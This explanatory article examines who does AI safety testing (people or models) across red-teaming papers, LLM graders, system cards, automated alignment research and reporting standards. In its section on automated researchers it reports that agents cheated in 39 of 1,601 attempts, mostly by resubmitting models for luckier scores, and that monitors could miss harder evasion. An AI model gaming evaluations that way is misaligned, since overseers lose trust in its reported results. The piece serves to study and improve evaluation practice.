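# How to tell whether AI safety evaluations, labels and red-team results were produced by machines or by people

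## Which parts of AI safety testing are done by machines, and which by people?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned to produce text by training on a very large body of text. Before releasing one, a company usually tests whether it will do harmful things on request, such as explaining how to make a weapon or writing a convincing fake news story. The company then publishes the results in a model report, which many developers call a system card. Outsiders rely on these reports to judge how safe the product is.

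AI safety tests involve three kinds of work. Labelling means attaching a judgement to data, such as "harmful" or "answer A is better", so that developers can use it to train or test a model. Grading means deciding whether a model's reply passed or failed. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, to find its faults. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to US military exercises during the Cold War, in which some soldiers played the enemy and red stood for the Soviet Union.

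Until about 2022, people did most of this work. Many were data workers, whom developers pay, often through an outside contractor, to produce, label, rate or check data. Now a developer can have one model write the attacks, a second model answer them, and an automated grader score the answers. When the grader is itself a language model, researchers call it an LLM judge. Developers describe such a test as automated, and a statement like this is called an automation claim. In ordinary usage, "automated" covers both a test in which nobody reads anything and one in which people wrote the questions and marking rules, checked the marks and threw out a quarter of them.

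### One safety test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot will help a user write fake news.

A safety test first needs requests to send to the AI system, which employees, hired crowds or a model can write. Gillespie and colleagues list the people who have done this for chatbots: company staff, more than 50 outside experts whom OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4, untrained crowdworkers, specialist vendors, and over 2,000 volunteers at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. They also point out that people mostly use "red-teaming" as a verb, which leaves the team unmentioned. Many researchers reuse existing requests instead of writing their own, such as the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular list.

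The chatbot then answers each request. This is the only step that requires a machine, and it produces transcripts that each contain a request and a reply.

Testers also need a rule for what counts as a failure, for example to decide whether an obviously silly fake news story is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined how 76 academic red-teaming papers defined harm. Five had their own definition, 23 used one from earlier work, 23 gave none, and 18 left the decision to whichever model did the scoring (a paper could fall into more than one category). So a person usually wrote the rule, but possibly years earlier, at another organisation and for another purpose.

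Most claims of automation apply to scoring. Of the 76 papers, 39 used a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe; 35 used an LLM judge; 14 searched replies for stock refusal phrases; and 13 used people. Many papers used more than one method.

Automated graders can judge the same replies differently. Wan and colleagues ran eight of them over 1,040 replies from two older open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, under one kind of attack. The first author also labelled every reply by hand and found that the attack had worked on 4.2% of the Llama-2 replies and 5.0% of the Llama-3 ones. The automated graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 replies, but 39 of the 48 replies that the first author marked as harmful were among the other 112. OpenAI's moderation filter made Llama-3 look clearly weaker than Llama-2, largely because it flagged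 refusals that mentioned bombs, while the HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look weaker. These contradictions are evident without the hand labels, which are weak evidence of the true rates because they come from one person, and which Wan and colleagues call only a reference point.

People also affect the results by choosing which marks count as failures. One of the LLM judges marked replies from 1 to 5. For the same set of marks, counting 3 and above as failures gave a failure rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

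People may then check the machine grader, usually by scoring a sample themselves and publishing how often they agree with it. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety awareness in everyday conversations, used Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader. The researchers audited 300 randomly chosen conversations and agreed with its safety verdicts on 269 of them (89.7%). In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look things up in documents before answering, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 6,920 responses and two people scored 100 of them. The two people agreed with the model on 96 and 95 responses, almost as often as they agreed with each other (97). However, they checked only 1.4% of the responses, and the task was fairly simple because the model only had to compare each response with a summary of the unsafe answer that the researchers expected.

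Researchers also have to decide what to do when labels conflict or are missing. The *DailySafe* researchers reviewed each disagreement in their sample, so a person made the final decision on those conversations and the rest were left to the model. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the judge returned an empty label for 5% of the responses, roughly 350, and the researchers counted them all as "false", meaning that they did not match the unsafe answer. In *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models in several languages, GPT-5.5 judged more than 62,000 items, but OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 300 and they went unscored. The researchers read 50 of the 300, found them all safe, and gave all 300 the same default labels. This was a reasonable shortcut that affected half a percent of the data, but neither the judge nor a person had considered the other 250 items individually, so their labels don't fit clearly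 into either category.

Even when a machine does the grading, people may have helped train it. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and if people labelled them, its grades reflect their judgement. Human judgement often shapes LLM judges too, because developers commonly refine chatbots using human rankings of their answers. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes the people who do this ranking and labelling as mostly low-paid generalists, plus some specialists such as doctors and lawyers.

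### Counting by items, by hours and by results

In a hypothetical run of the fake news test, a model grades 10,000 transcripts and flags 400 as failures. People read those 400 and overturn 100, leaving 300 reported failures. The automation rate is the share of the work that a machine completes without a person. Counted by transcript, the rate is 96%, because people read only 400 of the 10,000.

By items, it was 96% automated. People touched 400 transcripts out of 10,000, and the machine dealt with the other 9,600 alone.

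Measured in hours, the automation rate depends on how long people take to read each transcript, and flagged transcripts tend to be harder. If a person needs six minutes for each of 9,600 ordinary transcripts and fifteen for each of 400 flagged ones, reading everything by hand would take 1,060 hours. People read only the flagged ones, which took 100 hours, so the machine saved 91% of the labour. That figure leaves out preparation. Suppose staff also spent 40 hours writing scoring rules, which hand grading would need too, and 60 hours labelling a trial batch, which was needed only to check the automated grader. The totals are then 200 hours with the machine and 1,100 by hand, and the automation rate falls to 82%. Either figure is defensible, but a company that publishes one should state which hours it counted.

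The automation rate is zero when measured by final results, because a person confirmed each of the 300 reported failures. Without that review, the company would have reported 400 failures, and its published failure rate would have been 4% instead of 3%.

"Final results" also include passes. If the company publishes the 9,600 passes as well, all of which a machine settled alone, the automated share of verdicts is again 96%. The company could then truthfully describe the same week's work as "our grading was 96% automated" or "our staff confirmed every failure we report". A reader who sees only one of these statements will misunderstand how the grading was done.

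When people review only the outputs that a machine grader flags as failures, they can correct false alarms but can't catch failures the grader missed. Their review can therefore lower the measured failure rate but never raise it.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, gives some idea of how many harmful replies the judge misses. Two safety experts checked a random sample of 270 replies, including some the judge had passed, and agreed with the judge on 234. Of the 36 disagreements, 10 were false alarms and 26 were harmful replies the judge had passed. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the real violations, or 26 of roughly 194. That total adds the 26 misses to about 168 correct flags, a number calculated from the paper's report that 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts were right. The paper gives a false negative rate of 9.6% and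 describes it as one missed violation in ten, but that rate divides the 26 misses by all 270 replies, including the safe ones.

If the hypothetical grader missed failures in the same proportion, the 9,600 transcripts that nobody opened would contain about 46 more failures. A random audit of 300 of those transcripts would include one or two of them on average, and about one time in four it would include none.

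### Where the mixture came from

Three papers from 2022 set the pattern. The models in them are now several generations old, but the papers still show most clearly how human judgement enters automated testing, because they describe the people involved in unusual detail.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes red teaming done by people. Anthropic hired 324 workers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to talk with an AI assistant and try to get it to say something bad. They made 38,961 attempts. In each attempt, the same worker wrote the attack, picked the more harmful of two replies after each turn, and at the end rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately let the workers decide what "harmful" meant.

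They then used the workers' choices between replies to train a preference model, a program that scores how harmless a reply is, and ran it over the conversations. From then on a machine did the scoring, but it had learned what counts as harmful entirely from the workers' choices. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the scores probably reflect the taste of a few dozen people more than anyone's considered definition of harm.

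People did not agree much on how successful the attacks were. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the transcripts and rated each attack on a five-point scale. Their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49.

The human and machine scores also differed on whether larger models were harder to attack. In the workers' own ratings, size made no difference, but in the automated scores, the models that Anthropic had trained on human feedback became steadily harder to attack as they grew. This is weaker evidence for the training than it appears, because the training had rewarded those models for scoring well on the same kind of scorer, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

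A few months earlier at DeepMind, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had tried to automate the attack entirely in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They gave a language model the opening line "List of questions to ask someone" and had it generate half a million questions, more than a crowd of people could have written at a reasonable price. A chatbot answered them all, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) for offensive language.

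People still did some of the earlier work. Researchers wrote the opening line and trained the classifier on existing conversations in which paid human adversaries had tried to provoke chatbots, so what it flagged as offensive depended on those people's work. Perez and colleagues also warned that such classifiers are often wrong, and recommended that people or other classifiers check the results when one raises many false alarms.

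The model's attacks differed from those written by people. When the researchers rewarded the model for provoking offensive replies, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", for example in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The paid humans asked openly offensive questions 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the model's first batch. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different faults, and recommended using both.

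*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made AI labelling famous. It describes how an Anthropic assistant was trained to be harmless "without any human labels identifying harmful outputs". That is true, but people were involved in many other parts of the pipeline.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI training began with 182,831 requests designed to draw out harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a model shown some examples wrote the other 140,335. A second model, already trained on people's judgements of helpfulness, answered each request, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers had written the 16 principles, or "constitution", in what they call an ad hoc manner. They then trained a new model on the rewritten answers.

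That model then gave two answers to each request, and a separate feedback model picked the less harmful one, again following one of the principles. This produced 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers trained a preference model on these labels and on 135,296 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer, then used its scores as the reward for training the final assistant. To test the results, they had crowdworkers make 18,409 comparisons between 24 versions of the models.

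In Constitutional AI, machines produced all of the harmlessness labels, 57% of all the preference labels in the training mixture, and 77% of the hostile requests. The main evidence that the assistant was less harmful came from people. Bai and colleagues say they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but kept people out of the harmlessness labeling to demonstrate the technique. A company training a commercial product has no particular reason to separate human and AI labels this way. Bai and colleagues also warned that handing supervision to AI means automating decisions "and quite possibly obscuring" them.

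### Practice in 2026

People and machines still share the work, although machines now seem to do far more of the attacking and probing. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, that it engages crowd workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the same jobs the Mechanical Turk workers did in 2022. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for some. The card's chapter on chemical and biological weapons separates human-run evaluations from automated ones, which many such documents don't do.

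Anthropic also runs what it calls an automated behavioral audit, its broadest test of whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative or helps someone else misbehave. An independent digest of the method, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, describes how it worked for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. An investigator model set up a simulated situation, played the user, and could rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scored the target on about 30 kinds of behaviour. The audit ran 2,300 sessions this way, starting from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, all written by people.

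OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that models write many of the attacks. For one set of jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its own refusals), OpenAI used attacker models, such as GPT-Red, that it had instructed to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so Astra could not have practised against it. People write the prompts in other tests, some of which use difficult conversations that customers had with OpenAI's products. OpenAI also cites adversarial red teaming by humans.

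OpenAI says that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards. If a score improves from one card to the next, the model may have become safer, or the grader may have changed.

The company's monitoring of Astra inside its own offices follows the same pattern as the invented test. Software monitors every session in which the model uses tools. If the software detects possible misbehaviour, it pages a person, who can stop the work.

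## Why does it matter whether a machine or a person did the work?

When a company says that a machine ran its safety tests, readers may conclude that the company can test as quickly as it releases new models, that an outsider could rerun the tests, that the grader was independent of the model it graded, and that nobody had to read disturbing material. If the machine did research, they may also conclude that AI is starting to build AI. These conclusions depend on who did the work, so they can be false even if every grade is correct.

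### What readers conclude from an automation claim

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". If machines do the testing, a company that wants to test more needs only more computers. If people read the transcripts at six minutes each, 10,000 transcripts would take 25 people a week. A company that hides those 25 people will seem able to double its testing next month, when it would have to hire 25 more.

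Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company also uses software to monitor its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Each week the software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic published these numbers, but a reader who knew only that the company has "human review" would probably expect people to read a much larger share.

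To rerun a machine's grading, an outsider needs the same model, instructions and settings. Nobody can rerun human grading that way. If a company names a model as its grader but staff quietly corrected some of the grades, an outsider who repeats the test will get different results and won't know whether the cause was the staff, a change in the model, or chance.

Two graders are useful as a check on each other only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful replies. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of harmful replies will get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, the full 10% will, and the second grader adds nothing. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may well share that model's blind spots, because developers often train related models on similar data. Readers who believe that people did the second check will therefore trust the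 result too much if a model secretly did it. Hidden human labour is a problem because some readers trust an automated grader for having no stake in whether the product launches on time, and that reason disappears if employees who do have a stake can overrule it.

A company that falsely says machines read violent or sexual material hurts the data workers who read it, however good their labels are. It has little reason to arrange counselling or shorter shifts for people whose jobs it doesn't acknowledge. True claims can also mislead if readers take them to cover more than they do. For instance, Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness, but crowdworkers still wrote some of the hostile requests.

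Claims that AI is doing AI research could soon have legal consequences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little or no human help. To enforce such a limit, a regulator would probably need to know how much of the research machines do. Companies that now benefit from overstating automation to impress investors might present machine work as human if they were close to the limit.

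### If the grade is right, does it matter who gave it?

Many engineers would reply that only the accuracy of a grade matters. A hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know whether it gives dangerous advice, and a correct answer is equally useful from a nurse or a program. Human graders are also an unreliable standard. When Ganguli and colleagues asked reviewers to reread attacks, the reviewers agreed with one another only modestly, so a company that insisted on human grading might get slower results that were no better.

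Whether a machine or a person did the work doesn't matter when anyone can check the answer, such as whether a reply contains a particular password. It also doesn't matter for finished products that outsiders can test again. For example, a new training method that makes a model safer does so regardless of who thought of it.

Most safety grades can't be checked against an answer key, because there isn't one. An automated grader's accuracy figure is usually its rate of agreement with people on a sample, so it depends on the claim that people labelled that sample. If the people hired to do the labelling used a chatbot instead, 95% agreement means only that two models gave the same answers, and both could be wrong on the same items. Even someone who cares only about accuracy has to find out who produced the labels before trusting the figure.

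Two equally accurate graders can also make very different mistakes. If a tired person misgrades 50 replies out of 1,000, the mistakes are likely to be scattered. A model's 50 mistakes may all involve the same kind of reply. For example, Wan and colleagues tested a moderation filter that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. An attacker who discovers a consistent mistake can exploit it every time.

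Automatic grading may also lead testers to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, raised this possibility in *Research Update* (2025). In their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour. In a separate trial, developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though many of their tasks were about that long. The researchers suggested that AI does better on tasks that a program can score, so tests built from such tasks overstate how useful it is in practice. Their hypothesis concerned a model that is now well out of date, but the same problem could affect safety tests, because a program can easily check whether a model refused a request but not whether its advice to a distressed user was wise.

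### The automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic publicised a study in which Claude did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Anthropic had framed an earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), around how such research can keep up when models help build their successors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated alignment research on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

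For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and spent about 30 minutes training a small open model, such as Qwen3.5-2B or Olmo-3-7B. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If a model scored 0.4 before training and 0.7 afterwards, and the maximum was 1, the method's score was (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. A method that scored 0.9 on one test, 0.6 on another and 0 on a third would have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving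 results on only the easiest test.

The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. The top-ranked method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. On Petri, an open-source tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the selected methods beat the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods did not fully fix the faults, however. In experiments on sycophancy that removed one part of the system at a time, the complete system closed 23.3% of the gap in one comparison and 29.4% in another.

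Anthropic wrote in its public summary that the fixes improved the target tests "without degrading capabilities", but the check could miss small losses and losses in abilities it didn't test. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the model's score on one of three general ability tests fell clearly below the original, with no overlap between the margins of error. In their paper, they say more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserved general abilities.

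Anthropic's summary also reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a score. The machines could revise theirs repeatedly, and their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison and that picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. The inflation is probably too small to explain the 65-point difference. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. The chance to revise is a more serious problem, because nobody knows how well the human researchers would have done with the same feedback.

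People still did important parts of the work. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults, selected the tests, wrote the rules and decided how to pick the winning methods. They describe the result as a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, machines search for methods, and people refine those methods. Thirty runs that started from ideas written by human researchers did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need a person to tell them where to start, at least on problems with ready-made tests.

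In the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the later version, they replaced this with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment" and dropped "Reliably" from the title. The new wording is more accurate because a language model grades some of the tests, and its judgement is no more objective than a person's.

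The study also relied on Claude to check Claude. One Opus 4.8 monitor read each method's code before training and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test data. After the runs, another monitor searched the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating. Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4% of all attempts. That figure is better read as a minimum, because it excludes any cheating the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder could manipulate the tests.

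In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent submitted the same model again, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmitting got one method into the top three on its leaderboard. This shows that automatic scores can vary between runs even when the model hasn't changed, so anyone who reruns the study should expect slightly different numbers.

Outsiders can rerun the experiment because Chen and colleagues published their code and tests and used open models. They estimate that one agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model fees, plus hardware. The claim that the fixes work would be in doubt if the winning methods failed to beat the untrained models when outsiders repeated the training, or if the training data turned out to contain test questions. The claim that machines found the fixes would fail if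 the records contained evidence that a person had suggested or edited the winning methods during the runs. But if the system finds comparable fixes in a rerun with no human intervention, machines can do this work, even if someone intervened the first time.

One part of the study is much harder for outsiders to check, because repeating it would require access to Anthropic's unreleased early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for that version, which then scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the released model. This part is closer to the case that matters most, where one commercial model helps to train another.

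### Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no person involved). At AL3, Mint reports, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above.

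People therefore still set and supervised the tasks in the 26% of work that Claude "led", and they directed Claude closely in most of the rest. The news coverage left out some of this. Readers could easily take Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, to mean that nobody was supervising.

Anthropic based the figures on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The records could also overstate the machine's share of the work, because an agent leaves a written trace of nearly everything it does, while a researcher who solves a problem on the walk home may leave none.

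Rating errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 matter especially because so much work lies just below it. If exactly 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and the rater wrongly moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4 but made no other errors, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%, not 26%. The low February figure gives some reassurance that the rater did not make this mistake often. If the same model applied the same rules to both months, and a good deal of February's work was already at AL3, frequent errors of this kind would have put more than 1% of February's work at AL4. If the rater or the rules changed between the two months, the February figure doesn't provide this check, and part of the increase may come from the change.

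Like any automation rate, the index also depends on its unit. If the tasks that Claude leads take a fifth as long as the others, they make up 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the hours.

Human ratings aren't automatically better. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to assess how far AI had automated the company's research. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions, and earlier METR research showing that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

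Outsiders can see the scale and the percentages, but not the messages, the list of tasks or the individual ratings. Public tests of AI ability can't show them how much AI is speeding up AI development either, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. Other developers could produce the same index and have third parties validate it, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That would make companies easier to compare, but readers would still depend on whoever had seen the records.

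A fairly small study could refute the 26% figure. Anthropic could draw 300 tasks at random and have outside raters ask the staff involved how closely they had directed the work, then grade the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. This would estimate the true share to within about five percentage points. If the raters put 10% of the tasks at AL4, the published figure would be wrong. If they confirmed the 26% but found 15% when they regraded February's tasks by the same rules, the share would still have risen, but far less steeply than Anthropic reported.

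ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company is developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This doesn't confirm the 26%, because speed and share of work are different quantities. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all of it would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from somewhere else, such as work that people and Claude do together or more computing power.

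## What do published model reports say about who did the grading?

An outsider who wants to know who graded a safety test usually has to start with the developer's model report, and the developer decides how much to put in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposes a checklist of what a report should contain. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before publishing it. The checklist covers benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions, that measure whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Six of its 28 items concern graders.

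### Six items about graders

A program can score a multiple-choice benchmark by comparing the model's choices with an answer key. When a model answers in its own words, a person or another model has to judge the answer. STREAM has three items for human graders and three for automated ones. A report earns half a point for meeting an item's minimum and a whole point for meeting its full-credit level.

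| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders: who they were | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | Also how many there were and how the developer recruited them |
| Human graders: how they worked | What their instructions contained, and whether they graded blind | Also how many people graded each answer independently, and how they settled disagreements |
| Human graders: how far they agreed | Whether agreement was high | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or the reason why none is suitable and a description of the disagreements |
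| Automated grader: which model | The name of the base model | Also whether the developer modified it, and how |
| Automated grader: how it worked | Its instructions, and how it judged answers | Also an example prompt, redacted if necessary, and whether the developer combined several gradings of each answer |
| Automated grader: how it compared | Whether the developer compared it with experts, with another automated grader or with nothing, and who any experts were | Also a statistic for agreement, and whether it covers the whole test or a sample. If there was no comparison, a brief reason |

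McCaslin and colleagues wrote an example answer for each item, with invented details. In their examples for human grading, the developer recruits five people with doctorates in microbiology through an expert network and trains them for two hours. Three of them grade each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They spend an average of eight minutes on each question, and all three discuss the 23% of questions where their scores differ. A reader of such a report would know roughly how much human work went into the score.

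In the examples for automated grading, the developer has further trained the grader on 2,847 question-and-answer pairs graded by experts. A report that named only the base model would earn the minimum credit but leave out those experts. Another reason McCaslin and colleagues want the base model named is that earlier research found that automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably.

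In their example for the comparison item, three experts grade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their scores have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rank correlation measures only whether two graders put the answers in the same order. If the automated grader gave every answer one mark less than the experts did, the correlation would be perfect even though every score was too low. A harsh automated grader could therefore keep a dangerous model below the score at which its developer would start to worry, and the report would still get full credit.

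A report would get credit under STREAM even if its developer never compared its grader with anyone, as long as the report briefly explained why. This makes sense for a standard that covers reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test, but it means a high STREAM score is no reason to trust a grader.

The checklist also has separate branches for human and automated grading, although many tests use both. In the hypothetical fake news test, people overturned a quarter of the failures the machine had flagged. None of the six items covers how many automated grades people changed, so a developer could complete the automated branch without mentioning the human review. An assessor might catch the omission under another item, which covers scoring details that could affect the results, but only if something else in the report suggested that people had been involved.

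STREAM also leaves out red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do a task. Both can involve a lot of human work. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of STREAM's items to apply to these studies too, but warn that they would not be sufficient.

### When the details are too dangerous to publish

An automated grader's prompt may include a reference answer, which in a weapons test could be a correct laboratory procedure. Under STREAM, a developer can withhold such details without losing credit if it confirms in the report that it gave those specific details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute. That party must also supply an attestation, a signed statement about what it saw.

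McCaslin and colleagues don't specify what the attestation should contain, and the possible versions differ a lot in strength. An institute could state that it received the prompt, or that the prompt matches the public description, which would require somebody to read it. Only a statement that the named model produced the published grades and nobody altered them would settle who did the grading. To make that statement, the institute would need the grading records or would have to watch the test.

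Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, includes a summary by METR (2026) of its own evaluation. Under an unpaid agreement, METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. This is the closest a current model report comes to stating who did the grading, but it covers who ran the evaluation and who wrote the summary instead.

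METR states that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies, and it didn't assess the model's alignment. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its conclusion that Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing the company's researchers. This testing is useful independent evidence about what the model can do, but a reader who sees METR's name in the card could easily mistake it for a check on how Anthropic graded its own tests.

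### Three reports from 2025

In October 2025, three of STREAM's eight creators used it to score and compare the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They chose these reports partly for their unusual detail, so the results probably make the industry's reporting at the time look better than it was. The companies wrote all three reports before STREAM existed.

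For most benchmarks, two of the three researchers separately scored every applicable item. All three then met to settle disagreements, and in a few cases they voted. Only one researcher did the first pass on the Gemini report, because time was short. The researchers sent each company's safety team a summary of the scores and considered its objections before publishing.

For 16 of 23 items, at least one report met the minimum for at least one benchmark, and for eight of those, at least one report earned full credit. No report met the minimum for the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Reporting on individual benchmarks was much less complete than the combined figure suggests. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 items that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, but only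 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. For their best-documented benchmarks, the Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 items and the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

These totals combine all kinds of items, so a report could score 11 without naming any grader. The researchers published their verdict on each item, with reasons, in files that accompany the paper. The paper concentrates on other omissions, such as the Gemini report's lack of scores from human experts.

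OpenAI changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic, and Reed and colleagues describe the o3 report's explanation of the change as very clear. The change meant that a person or a machine now had to judge the answers, which the original test didn't require. McCaslin and colleagues cite the same report as an example of automated grading.

The other example is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's designer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model must select every correct choice. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A program can mark both versions, but people chose the scoring rules, and that choice determined whether o3 showed a gain over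 o1. A report that said only that a program marked the test would omit this human decision.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that three reports from one spring may not represent the industry, and that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores. They also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. All three models are now well out of date.

### The wording in late 2026

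Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) highlights the model's results on an "automated behavioral audit", which the company calls "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". STREAM doesn't formally cover alignment tests, but its questions about graders apply just as well. The word "automated" means the relevant questions are the ones about automated grading, but it doesn't show which model graded, what instructions it had, or whether anyone compared its grades with a person's.

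Anthropic also writes that the audit tests Claude "across thousands of simulated scenarios", but the number of scenarios doesn't show who wrote them. People wrote the starting descriptions when Anthropic ran the audit on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the independent digest of that earlier audit, a judge model did the scoring. A strict assessor would still give the Opus 5.5 card no credit for this, because STREAM requires the information to be in the model report itself. That rule is sensible here, since a developer may change its grader between models.

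The executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives more information about who made the final decisions. On biological and chemical risk, Anthropic writes that the model "differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1" and did not improve on several "weaknesses we considered disqualifying for CB-2". CB-2 is the company's term for the ability to help create novel weapons. The phrase "we considered" indicates that people weighed the evidence, whoever or whatever produced the scores. A summary can reasonably leave out the graders, and STREAM's assessors would look for them in the description of each test.

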